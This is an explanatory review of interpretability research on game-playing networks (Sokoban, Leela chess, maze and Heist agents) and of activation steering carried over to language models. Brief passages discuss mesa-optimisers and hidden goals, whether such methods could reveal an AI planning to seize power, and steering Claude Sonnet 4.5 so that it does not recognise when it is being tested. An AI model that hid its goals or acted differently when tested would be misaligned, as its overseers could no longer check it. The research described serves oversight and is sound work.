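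The agent also gained extra time to think on its own. Before touching a box, it sometimes walked in a small loop, although every step reduced its reward. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these loops on levels of medium difficulty, and most began within the first five steps. When they made the agent think for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. In another test, they replaced each loop with an equal number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent 30 steps or more making the same moves that had originally followed the loop.

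The researchers also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. It stood still more often, but the total time it spent cycling or standing still hardly changed. The cycles therefore seem to be mostly a way to get more computation, though some may be accidents.

When FAR AI announced these results on an online forum, a reader asked how anyone knew that the network used the extra time to plan. It might instead be extracting more complicated features from the current board, as a deeper network without a memory would. The agent's behaviour can't show which is happening, because both processes would benefit from more computation.

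### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues studied the internals of a Sokoban network of the same design. They define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting that evaluation influence what the agent does. They looked for evidence of planning in three stages.

First they trained probes to predict the box pushes described earlier and the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. The simplest probes used only the 32 activations that one layer holds for a single square, yet they did far better than probes given the board instead. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network stores information about what is expected to happen on a square at that square's position in its channels.

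In the second stage, Bush and colleagues watched plans form by drawing an arrow on every square where the probes detected a planned push or step. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. As the network kept computing, several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, an obvious short route appeared first, but a longer one replaced it because the short route was blocked. In another, the planned target for a box changed. Bush and colleagues hand-picked these examples and present them as qualitative evidence.

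In the third stage, researchers changed the agent's plan. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations had usually sent the agent along the longer of two routes in 200 simple levels. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 data points from difficult levels. They edited the activations so that their probe would read a different direction for a box, and the agent pushed the box that way 49.3% of the time. Often it did not because the new push would have ruined the level. When the researchers tried every other direction and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level, the figure rose to 82.5%. For the agent's own steps, the best figure was only 20.7%.

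These results answer part of the forum reader's question. The box probe could predict more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. During thinking steps, the plan decoded by the probe became longer and more accurate although the board didn't change. Plans were worse than usual when the agent began to pace, and they improved faster during a cycle than at comparable moments outside one. But a sceptic could still say that each arrow is a complicated feature of the board, which the network detects without working out any consequences. Ruling that out required showing how one arrow leads to the next.

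### From arrows to an algorithm

Taufeeque and colleagues presented such an account in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They inspected the 96 channels directly and found that they could read the plan without a probe. In 20 channels, a strong activation at a square means a box there will later move in a particular direction. Ten more do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight relay the next move, and nobody could interpret the remaining 21.

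Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. If the agent will push one box right across a square and later push another down across the same square, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

The plan grows through *kernels*, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square to combine nearby values. The kernels in its recurrent layers are three squares wide, so each application can move information only one square.

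In the earlier puzzle, the target is two squares below the box and two to the right. Written as (row, column), the box is at (1,1) and the target is at (3,3). On an open floor, the box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

The kernels that read the picture start the process near the box and the target. At (1,1), they activate both "down" and "right". They activate "right" at (3,2) and "down" at (2,3), because those pushes put the box on the target.

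*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these fragments. "Down" spreads from (1,1) to (2,1), while "right" spreads backwards from (3,2) to (3,1). Other kernels make the turns. A push down from (2,1) would bring the box to (3,1), so these kernels activate "right" at (3,1), and the two fragments join into a complete route. The route that starts to the right forms in the same way. The channels that mark targets supply negative values that stop the kernels from extending the route past the target.

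The box now has two possible first pushes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, and the strongest wins. Suppose that "down" has a value of 0.6 and "right" 0.5, and that each loses half of the other's value in every round:

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

In the third round "right" falls below zero, and the agent will push the box down. These numbers are invented. In the real network a small lead grows in the same way, but the extension kernels keep reinforcing the stronger direction so that it doesn't fade too. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and saw one take over within a couple of steps. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

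If there is a wall at (3,2), the route that starts downwards reaches (3,1), turns right and runs into it. To backtrack, the network gives the wall a negative value, and the same kernels that extend a route carry this value back along it, through (3,1) and (2,1) to the box. This weakens "down" at the box, and "right" can take over.

The team followed a case like this on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backwards from the target continued straight where it should have turned, because the kernels for going straight have larger weights. The path hit a wall, and the negative value travelled back and allowed the correct route to form. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network's plan went through the wall.

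They repeated the experiment on moments from 512 levels when part of a plan had suddenly faded beside a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The team attributes this difference to negative values in short-term channels also serving other purposes, such as suppressing rival directions.

Once the network has a path for a box, it copies the path into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent pushes from behind. A few other channels pick out the next move and spread it across the board for the final layers to read. After each move, the new picture cancels the part of the plan the agent has carried out.

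This account largely answers the forum reader. The network extends a path by computing where a push would take the box, and it backtracks when the path meets an obstacle. One could still call this feature extraction, but the features include the consequences of possible actions.

### How well the explanation holds up

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps. They still let the network recompute what it could from the latest picture.

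| Channels erased | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 shows that the path channels matter more than the same number of other channels. The fall of 10.5% shows that the other channels also help solve levels.

The team then tried to change the agent's next move at 10,000 moments by editing channels according to their labels. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the agent's channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The team thinks the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that were merely correlated with the plan. This problem could also affect research on larger networks, where a probe may be the only tool researchers have.

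The explanation also helped the team repair a failure, which is better evidence of understanding than a description of levels they had already studied. They had replaced the network's final layers with a simple probe so that it could play on larger boards than it was trained on. The network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15, because its plans faded with distance. A 20% increase in the weights that maintain and extend plans let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 without further training. Larger increases could leave it stuck on a wrong path.

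The description is still approximate. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the board and the future moves that its label refers to. The correlation with the real activations was 66.4% for the box channels and 48% for the channels that combine directions. They regard these correlations as lower bounds, because their simple formula couldn't capture how activations build up over time or how rejected plans linger in them. The correlations were below 20% when the formula used the board alone, so the channels do contain information about future moves.

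Some of the agent's behaviour also remains unexplained. It sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the team doesn't know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason. The main mechanisms appeared in four other networks with the same design, but a different kind of network might solve Sokoban differently.

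Several standard interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and an automated search for circuits, did not work well here. The team made progress mainly by looking at all the channels and then working out what the weights between them did.

### A plan, and perhaps a goal

In a talk about the work, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". To support this, they need to show that it has an objective as well as a plan, and they point to "sort of a value function" in the path channels. Targets produce positive activations and obstacles produce negative ones. Both spread along possible routes, and the network selects the route with the strongest activation.

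However, these values don't match the reward, which favours shorter routes. The team tested this on a level where one route for a box took 13 pushes and another took seven. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, it kept the short one.

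The network therefore seems to favour whichever plan is easier to complete, regardless of its total length. It usually takes the shorter route because it builds paths square by square from both ends, and a short path tends to connect first. The activations that determine its choice don't record length, so reading them without studying how they change would have given a wrong idea of which routes the network takes.

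The network does search in a modest sense, since it can hold two routes at once and discard one. The evidence that it explicitly represents an objective, as a mesa-optimiser must, is much weaker. The network represents where the targets are and builds its plans from them, but nobody has found a part that represents "get the boxes onto the targets" and could be given a different objective. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, editing the activations to change which target the agent would use next worked in at most 13.2% of cases.

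Thomas Bush looked for goals more directly in a separate study, *Searching for Goals*. He pursued John Wentworth's idea of finding where an agent keeps its goal and replacing it with another. Bush considered this infeasible in Sokoban, so he trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for a series of achievements. Bush hoped such a varied game would encourage the agent to develop general long-term reasoning that could serve different goals.

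He first trained probes to predict which goal the agent was pursuing. They were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations, because what to do next is often obvious from the situation. The first probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that the agent represented a goal. Steering the agent with their vectors also didn't make it pursue other goals.

Next he trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough to make it do as well at the new task as the retrained copy.

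Bush thinks the transplant more likely strengthened existing habits, such as attacking a nearby cow, than replaced the agent's goal. He concludes that the agent has reflexes that can be at least partly redirected, but no long-term reasoning that can be pointed at a new goal. Each task seemed to have its own set of weights, so he saw no way to give the agent a goal it hadn't already learned something about. The small number of weights is also less surprising because Bush had penalised changes to the weights during the extra training.

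Bush's result shows that an agent can play a complicated game well without a goal that researchers can locate and replace. The Sokoban network may still have a goal, since the two agents differ in design, game and training.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela's network is normally paired with a program that searches through possible moves. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied the network without that program, so it had to choose each move in a single pass. It still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network. It is also a transformer, and treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token.

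Unlike the Sokoban agent, Leela's network is trained to imitate the results of search. It learns to reproduce how often a search program explored each move, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. The version that Jenner's team studied learned from the records of an earlier model's searches. Signs of look-ahead are therefore less surprising than in Sokoban, and they are weaker evidence of what a network learns from reward alone.

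In one of the team's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

The team tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position that altered the best move, then copied the resulting activations into the run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would end had an unusually large influence. In layer 10, replacing its activations reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square and the squares of the first move and of the change, the most influential square in each puzzle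 reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads follow the way knights, bishops or rooks move. The researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's square, so that Leela couldn't use them to work out what the piece would do there. This had at least as large an effect in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

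Finally, the team trained a probe to predict the third move. It was right 92% of the time in layer 12, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network reached only 15%. The 92% figure applies to a narrow set of positions. The researchers kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, all solved by Leela but not by a weaker network. They also trained the probe only where Leela found a single clearly best continuation. Many of the puzzles involve sacrifices, and the results were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

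*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer puzzles. The squares of the fifth and seventh moves also affected Leela's choice in some positions, and the same head in layer 12 contributed. The seventh move appears to be near the limit of its look-ahead, since the probe's accuracy there was low, though still higher than for an untrained network. The mechanism varied greatly between kinds of puzzle. The head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and no single head had a strong effect when all three moves landed on different squares.

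Cruz also tested whether Leela compares alternatives, which Jenner's team had not done systematically. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela choose the other. This is the best evidence on the question so far, and it suggests that the network considers more than one line. But a network that had only learned to recognise two attacking patterns might also switch to the second when the first was disturbed. A full search would also have to take the opponent's replies into account. Probes could partly predict those replies, but patching gave no clear sign that they mattered directly when they landed on squares of their own.

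### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

A reader of Jenner's post about the paper thought that all of the paper's evidence was compatible with pattern recognition. With enough training, a network could learn that the knight move to g6 tends to win when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could also learn exceptions, such as when a bishop can return to block the check. Such a network would need to represent whether the rook could move to h4, so tampering with the activations at h4 would harm its play even though it never worked through the moves.

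Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A pattern might apply only to those exact squares, to any rook on that file, or to any rook delivering checkmate, and a pattern that is general enough becomes an algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. The attention heads he had found worked in many positions, which suggested a shared mechanism for considering future moves. The reader answered that real look-ahead should also work for combinations unlike any in the training data.

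The reader then tried to test this on 1,895 composed chess problems with exactly one winning move. Leela estimates the chance of winning, and if it chose the right move because it had found the checkmate, that estimate should have been high. Leela chose the winning move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its estimate in those cases averaged only about 40%, compared with around 30% when it missed the move. The estimates were similar for near and distant checkmates. When White was far behind in pieces, the estimate fell to almost zero, even though Leela had picked the winning move.

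The reader concluded that deliberate calculation contributes little to Leela's strength. Jenner thought the problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, because it looked natural. His team had filtered its own puzzles partly to avoid this. But he agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the reader agreed that the results didn't rule out look-ahead. The test shows that Leela can choose a winning move without recognising that it wins, at least in unusual positions.

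Later research has added to both sides. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that "learned priors override look-ahead" in the same network, where a prior is the network's learned inclination towards certain moves. If so, finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict its choice, because something else may overrule it. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports problems with a similar experiment on another chess transformer, with 270 million parameters. A direction in the network's activations indicated whether a piece was pinned, and changing the activations along that direction altered the network's evaluation. But two control tests, one of them using a direction for a broader concept, cast doubt on what the change meant.

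*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) goes further into Leela's workings by replacing its components with substitutes in which only a few features are active at a time, which makes the steps of a computation easier to follow. A detailed case study traces tactical considerations that could be checked by experiment. The paper also finds that Leela develops several lines of reasoning in parallel, which fits its output, a score for every legal move at once.

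### What Jenner's team did not learn

Jenner was surprised by how easily one could show that Leela sometimes looked ahead and still understand little about how it did so. He had assumed that finding evidence of search and understanding the network would go together.

He doubted that such a general understanding would help much with safety, which is partly why he judged the project "only mildly useful" for it. A researcher looking for a dangerous part of a network might find it more easily with a probe, without a broad theory of how the network works. When a commenter on Jenner's post hoped that similar methods could reveal whether an AI was planning to seize power, Jenner gave reasons for caution. Chess has simple, known rules and favours look-ahead unusually strongly. Strong chess programs can also provide the right answer and the reasons for it, whereas in a realistic case people might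 not know why an AI had acted as it did.

Jenner offered a simpler test of what his team had learned, which was whether their results would have revealed it if Leela were pursuing some other objective that usually coincided with winning. He did not think so, though he was reasonably optimistic that a great deal more work on Leela could make this possible.

### Why one network gave up more than the other

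In both networks, researchers can read future moves from the activations and change the current move by editing those activations. In the Sokoban network, they can also follow a plan as it grows, see one route suppress another, and make the network plan a route through a wall by changing values they had identified in advance. Nobody has given a comparable account of how Leela develops a line of play, rejects it and switches to another.

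Size is only part of the reason. The Sokoban network applies the same layers repeatedly, so researchers can watch its plan change from one step to the next. Leela passes each position once through 15 different layers, and any search must be spread across them. A push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, which suits the network's small kernels. A chess piece can cross the whole board, and its effect depends on many other pieces.

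The Sokoban network is the better understood of the two agents, and it is also less like a language model. Leela is a transformer, and researchers could study it with tools and ideas from work on language models, but their explanation of it remains far less complete. Methods don't transfer easily even between these two small agents. Sparse autoencoders were of little use on the Sokoban network, while Lin and colleagues made progress on Leela with a related technique.

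## Whether findings carry over: from a maze agent to steering language models

Whether studying game-playing agents can help people understand language models depends on what they expect to carry over. It could be a general claim about networks, such as the CoinRun study's hypothesis that networks develop interpretable features only if their training levels are diverse enough. It could be a method. A method can fail to carry over even between two game-playing networks, but it may also work on a new network and find entirely different things there. Or it could be research skill, since someone who has spent a year on a maze agent may have learned to recognise a misleading result.

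These claims need different evidence. A fact about a game-playing agent carries over only if it is also true of language models, which someone has to check. A method has to work on language models and help researchers learn something they wouldn't soon have learned otherwise. It is easiest to believe that skill carries over, but that gives little reason to study a game-playing agent, because people can also develop the skill on small language models.

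Steering is the best-known technique that may carry over from small agents to language models. Alex Turner and his collaborators tried it on a maze agent in early 2023 and on a language model a few months later.

### Predicting and redirecting the mouse

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese placed within a top-right region of a different size. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network whose region was five squares by five.

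For their paper, the researchers repeated their analysis of when the mouse chose the cheese over the corner, using about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the two routes divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. This improvement shows that the choice depended on the maze's layout.

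The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals, each of which becomes stronger in certain situations. Of their findings, this one would matter most if it were also true of language models.

They then looked for the goals inside the network. They picked out by eye 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network whose high activations followed the cheese around the maze. To test these channels, they replaced the activations with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but also something else.

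Averaged over every square, the effect was much smaller. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the researchers chose the other maze without regard to the cheese's location, and by 0.88% when they matched the location. For 11 other channels picked at random, matching the location made almost no difference. These figures were weaker than Turner would have expected, though an average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

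One experiment changed a single activation out of 32,768. The researchers set one point in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to that point.

It is harder to say how often this worked, because the paper measures success by an average probability per step along the shortest route. If the mouse takes the four steps of a route with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the average (the fourth root of their product) is 0.73, but the mouse follows the whole route only 29% of the time. Editing channel 55 scored 0.647 in 13-by-13 mazes, and editing all 11 channels scored 0.695. These scores are not the share of runs that succeeded. When a reader asked for that share, Turner guessed about 50% for targets at the top left and 14% for those at the bottom right.

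The mouse was harder to steer to targets farther from its usual route to the top-right corner. Real cheese on a square attracted it more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

### The cheese vector

The cheese vector was the first thing Turner tried, before anyone on the team had noticed channel 55. In the original post about the project, the researchers explain it with an imaginary layer that has only two activations. At the starting square these are (1, 3) with the cheese present and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is

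(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

Now suppose the mouse has moved and the activations are (2, 5). Subtracting the vector gives (1, 4), and the network computes its next move from those values instead.

At the starting square, subtracting the vector has exactly the same effect as deleting the cheese, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) gives (0, 2). But the researchers computed the vector only once, at the start, and subtracted it at every later step. If removing the cheese at the later square would have given (1, 3.5), the subtraction comes close but doesn't match it, and the rest of the network isn't guaranteed to behave sensibly.

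In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of a similar size made its behaviour somewhat incoherent, so disturbance alone did not explain the effect. Adding the vector did almost nothing. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

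Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested an explanation for both limits. Subtracting the vector might hide the cheese at one particular place, while adding it would signal cheese that the network had already detected. In some mazes, but not others, the mouse behaved just as it would have with no cheese there.

As a further test, a reader proposed subtracting a cheese vector at each layer in turn. In the input picture, the subtraction would erase the cheese. It should also work in later layers if they were still only decoding the picture, and it might stop working where the network began to plan.

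### Whether channel 55 encodes a belief or a desire

The researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". Another reader asked why the channel wasn't simply a record of where the cheese was. Moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about the cheese's location, and the channel appeared to track that belief.

The researchers replied that several channels encode the cheese's location, and each seems to encourage the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions. They also said that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that is normally where the cheese is. By that definition, changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location also changes its motivation. Any motivation must eventually reduce to steps that don't look like motivation, so finding such a step isn't a reason to look for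 the real motive elsewhere.

The reader agreed with the last point but doubted that editing beliefs would give people control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to know which false belief would make it put the red balls in the blue basket. People might be able to change its values more reliably. The researchers accepted this and said they were more interested in how training builds motivations than in redirecting an advanced AI by editing its beliefs.

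The reader's interpretation is the simpler one. A mouse with a fixed tendency to approach cheese and a false belief about where the cheese is would behave as the edited mouse did. A follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found a channel near the end of the network that seemed to represent a direction rather than a location. Its activations summed to about 36 in two of eight example mazes, both with routes to the cheese that led up, and to at most 10.4 in the other six. The network therefore seems to represent where the cheese is and, in a later layer, which way to go. None of these experiments found a separate representation of the cheese as worth having.

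As with the targets in Sokoban, though, the two interpretations are hard to separate, because the mouse has no other use for the location. If the mouse sometimes had to avoid cheese, researchers could edit channel 55 and see whether it then avoided a different place.

### Adding "Love" to GPT-2

In May 2023, two months after the maze post, Turner and others announced that a similar subtraction worked on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Turner, Ulisse Mini and Monte MacDiarmid worked on both projects, and David Udell helped write up both. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) is the paper that followed.

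They subtracted the model's activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added a multiple of the difference to the activations for the first few tokens of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful".

Some of the effects were large. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that contained words about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. When Llama 3, a newer model from Meta, was asked to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, steering raised its success rate from 41.7% to 66.9%. For continuing positive reviews in a negative tone, the rate rose from 13.8% to 26.8%. However, the steered text was less fluent, and toxic language in another test fell by only about 5%. The wedding vector hardly affected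 GPT-2-XL's answers to factual questions, but the researchers had not tested how steering affects reasoning.

The printed examples are weaker evidence than these measurements. For each one, the researchers chose the most compelling of three attempts, after trying different pairs of prompts. They also left out one of the 12 vectors they had planned to show, because its results were unimpressive.

The method the team used to steer the maze agent also worked on language models, but most of what they had learned about how the method behaved did not carry over. Adding a vector was the usual way to steer GPT-2-XL, even though adding the cheese vector had no effect on the maze agent. The wedding vector worked across many prompts, unlike the cheese vector, which depended on where the cheese was. The researchers also had to search for a good vector strength in language models, while adjusting it in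 the maze had made no appreciable difference.

It is doubtful that even the choice of layer carries over. Turner and colleagues write that steering works best in the middle layers, as the maze study and earlier work had led them to expect. But their wedding vector worked best at layer 6, near the start of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers.

They also speculate that steering changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities", which is how they had described the mouse. Their experiments measured topics, sentiment and toxicity, and none of these shows that the model has goals, since a model could keep talking about weddings without pursuing any goal.

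By January 2024, Nina Rimsky, Turner and others had extended the method to Llama 2, a larger model. Anthropic later used vectors of this kind, along with others, to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising when it was being tested. Research on the technique continues in papers such as *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which cites the GPT-2 work.

### Who steered language models first

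In May 2024, Anthropic briefly offered "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had strengthened one feature inside it. Turner returned to the maze post to claim credit for predicting that such techniques would be important. He wrote that in January 2023, "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors", he had given a 60% probability that the cheese-vector method would be a big deal for language models.

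The forecast in the post is more specific than Turner later remembered. He gave a 60% chance that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without retraining. On 4 March he lowered this to 35%, after several similar vectors had failed on the mouse. Five days later he raised it to 65% because of further results and related work he had learned about. If changing topics and sentiment counts as changing values, it was still a good forecast to make after seeing the method work on only a few mazes.

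The claim about timing is wrong, because Subramani, Suresh and Peters had already steered the smallest version of GPT-2 in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, published in May 2022. For each sentence, they used gradient descent, a step-by-step search for better values, to find what they called a steering vector, which made the model produce that sentence when they added it to the activations.

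Subramani and colleagues also averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews and for 100 negative ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding the result to the vector for a new sentence could reverse its sentiment. In one example, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." They also found that vectors worked best in the middle of the network, so researchers did not need the maze study to suggest this.

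The maze post itself cites Subramani's work, and other researchers had done related work even earlier. Turner and colleagues cite a 2020 system by Dathathri and others that used a separate classifier to push a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute. Researchers working on images had added a "smile" direction to a face-generating model in 2016, and arithmetic on word vectors goes back to 2013.

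Turner's team can claim, more narrowly, to have made steering much less work to try. They computed each steering vector as the difference between a network's ordinary activations on two inputs, without gradient descent or a collection of labelled sentences. Of the earlier methods they compare with theirs, all those that changed a language model's activations needed a search for each new vector.

But other researchers soon found a similar method without studying a maze agent. In June 2023, Kenneth Li and others published a way to steer a language model towards true statements using differences between its activations on true and false ones. Turner and colleagues say that Li's group developed it independently. The method was slightly more complex, since it needed dozens of examples and used probes to decide where to intervene. However, it appeared within a month of the GPT-2-XL post, which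 suggests that researchers would soon have found simple ways to steer language models even without the maze work.

The maze research contributed less to Golden Gate Claude than Turner's comment implies, because Anthropic had found its bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, not by subtracting one run's activations from another's. Turner also says that work on a "truth vector" in language models inspired the cheese vector. The idea therefore went from language models to the maze agent and back. The maze research probably simplified it and led to its use in language models slightly sooner.

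The project also trained its researchers. Turner, Mini and MacDiarmid moved quickly from the maze to a language model, and they report that their paper's first author got several striking results within an hour of first using the technique there. Practice on the mouse may explain this, but steering may also just be easy. Nobody has compared researchers who started on games to similar researchers who started on small language models, so there is no good evidence that games teach these skills better.

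### What another game and a poem showed

Heist comes from the same collection of games as the maze. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, and then takes a gem. A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained a network on Heist to find out how an agent with several targets chooses between them. If facts about small agents carry over anywhere, they should carry over to a game this similar.

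The maze agent had channels that tracked its one target. In the later layers, where the Heist agent chose its target, the same channels responded to all four objects, rather than some to the blue key and others to the gem. The strength of their activations indicated which object was next. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of these layers did not separate the objects either. A few channels in the first layer did detect particular objects.

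The study explains this as *spatial gating*, in which strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit and fade towards zero as it collects what is there. In one episode, a channel's average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8. When the student set activations to zero in some arms of a cross-shaped maze, the agent always went to one of the other arms.

The student also found an unusual way to steer the agent, by adding the same number to every activation in one layer. With all the objects within reach, the agent normally went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 made it choose the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. Vectors like the cheese vector worked much less well.

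The Heist agent uses information in the negative values to choose where to go, whereas in the maze agent's channel 55 the positive values mattered, and Mini and colleagues suspected that the negative ones were "random garbage". A researcher who relied on the maze result might have ignored the most useful numbers in the Heist network.

The comparison has limits. The Heist network has five convolutional layers and the maze network has 15, so the difference in results could come from the network as well as the game. Most of the results come from a single point in training, and large offsets push the activations outside their usual range. Even so, the two studies show that a finding about one small agent may not hold for another that plays a closely related game.

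Researchers have also found evidence of planning in language models. In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line that ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit".

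This is look-ahead, as in chess and Sokoban, but to a future word instead of a future move. Having two candidates also resembles a simple search. Anthropic's researchers had expected the model not to plan its rhymes. Others had already published signs of planning in Leela and a Sokoban agent, but evidently this had not convinced them that a language model would plan too.

Training may have produced look-ahead in all of these networks without anyone building in a planning procedure. But researchers know this about Claude only because they looked inside Claude. The details also differ. The Sokoban agent extends a path from one square to the next, and nobody has found a similar mechanism behind Claude's rhymes.

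Methods have more often moved from language models to games. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela with activation patching and attention-head analysis, both already common in language model research. Lin and colleagues later studied Leela with sparse replacement components closely related to those Anthropic used to study the rhymes. Game research has also produced some ideas for language model research, such as Jenner's use of a weaker network to filter puzzles, but steering is the only one with a well-documented path to frontier models.

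### Trying one method on both

A method that works on both kinds of network allows a more direct comparison. One candidate is *susceptibilities*, which researchers at the organisation Timaeus developed for language models. In *Structural Inference*, Baker et al. (2026) used them to distinguish groups of attention heads with different functions in a transformer with 3 million parameters. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) then adapted the method to another agent that controls a mouse looking for cheese.

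The method starts from the idea that a trained network can be simple or complex in a particular sense. If many small changes to its parameters leave its performance almost unchanged, its solution is simple. If most of them spoil it, the solution is complex. For an agent, the researchers measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the agent's own:

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

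where w stands for the network's parameters.

A susceptibility estimates how much the complexity of one part of the network would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common. To calculate it, the researchers sample many slightly altered copies of the network and measure how regret changes, both overall and from that position. A large value suggests that the part matters for handling positions of that kind.

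The mouse lives in an open 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of training episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The mouse learns in three stages. It first moves up or left at random, ignoring the cheese, then heads for the top-left corner, and finally learns to go straight to the cheese wherever it is. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), a companion paper, reports that regret drops and complexity jumps at each change of stage.

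In the first stage, when the mouse ignored the cheese entirely, a small group of starting positions already stood out in the susceptibilities, though not in the mouse's behaviour. In these positions the cheese was next to the top-left corner, and the mouse was on the top row or in the left-hand column, where its usual moves would miss the cheese. When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, only 67% of the networks reached the third stage, compared with 91.4% normally and 89% when the researchers removed a mirror-image set.

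The researchers also checked the method by steering. In networks trained with the cheese placed anywhere, susceptibilities often stood out for one or two starting directions, such as directly to the right of the cheese, although the mouse played almost perfectly from all of them. For each direction, the researchers moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse and computed the difference in activations. They then measured how much of that difference they had to add before the network stopped favouring a step towards the cheese. In a late layer, the directions that stood out were harder to steer in 76% of 79 networks.

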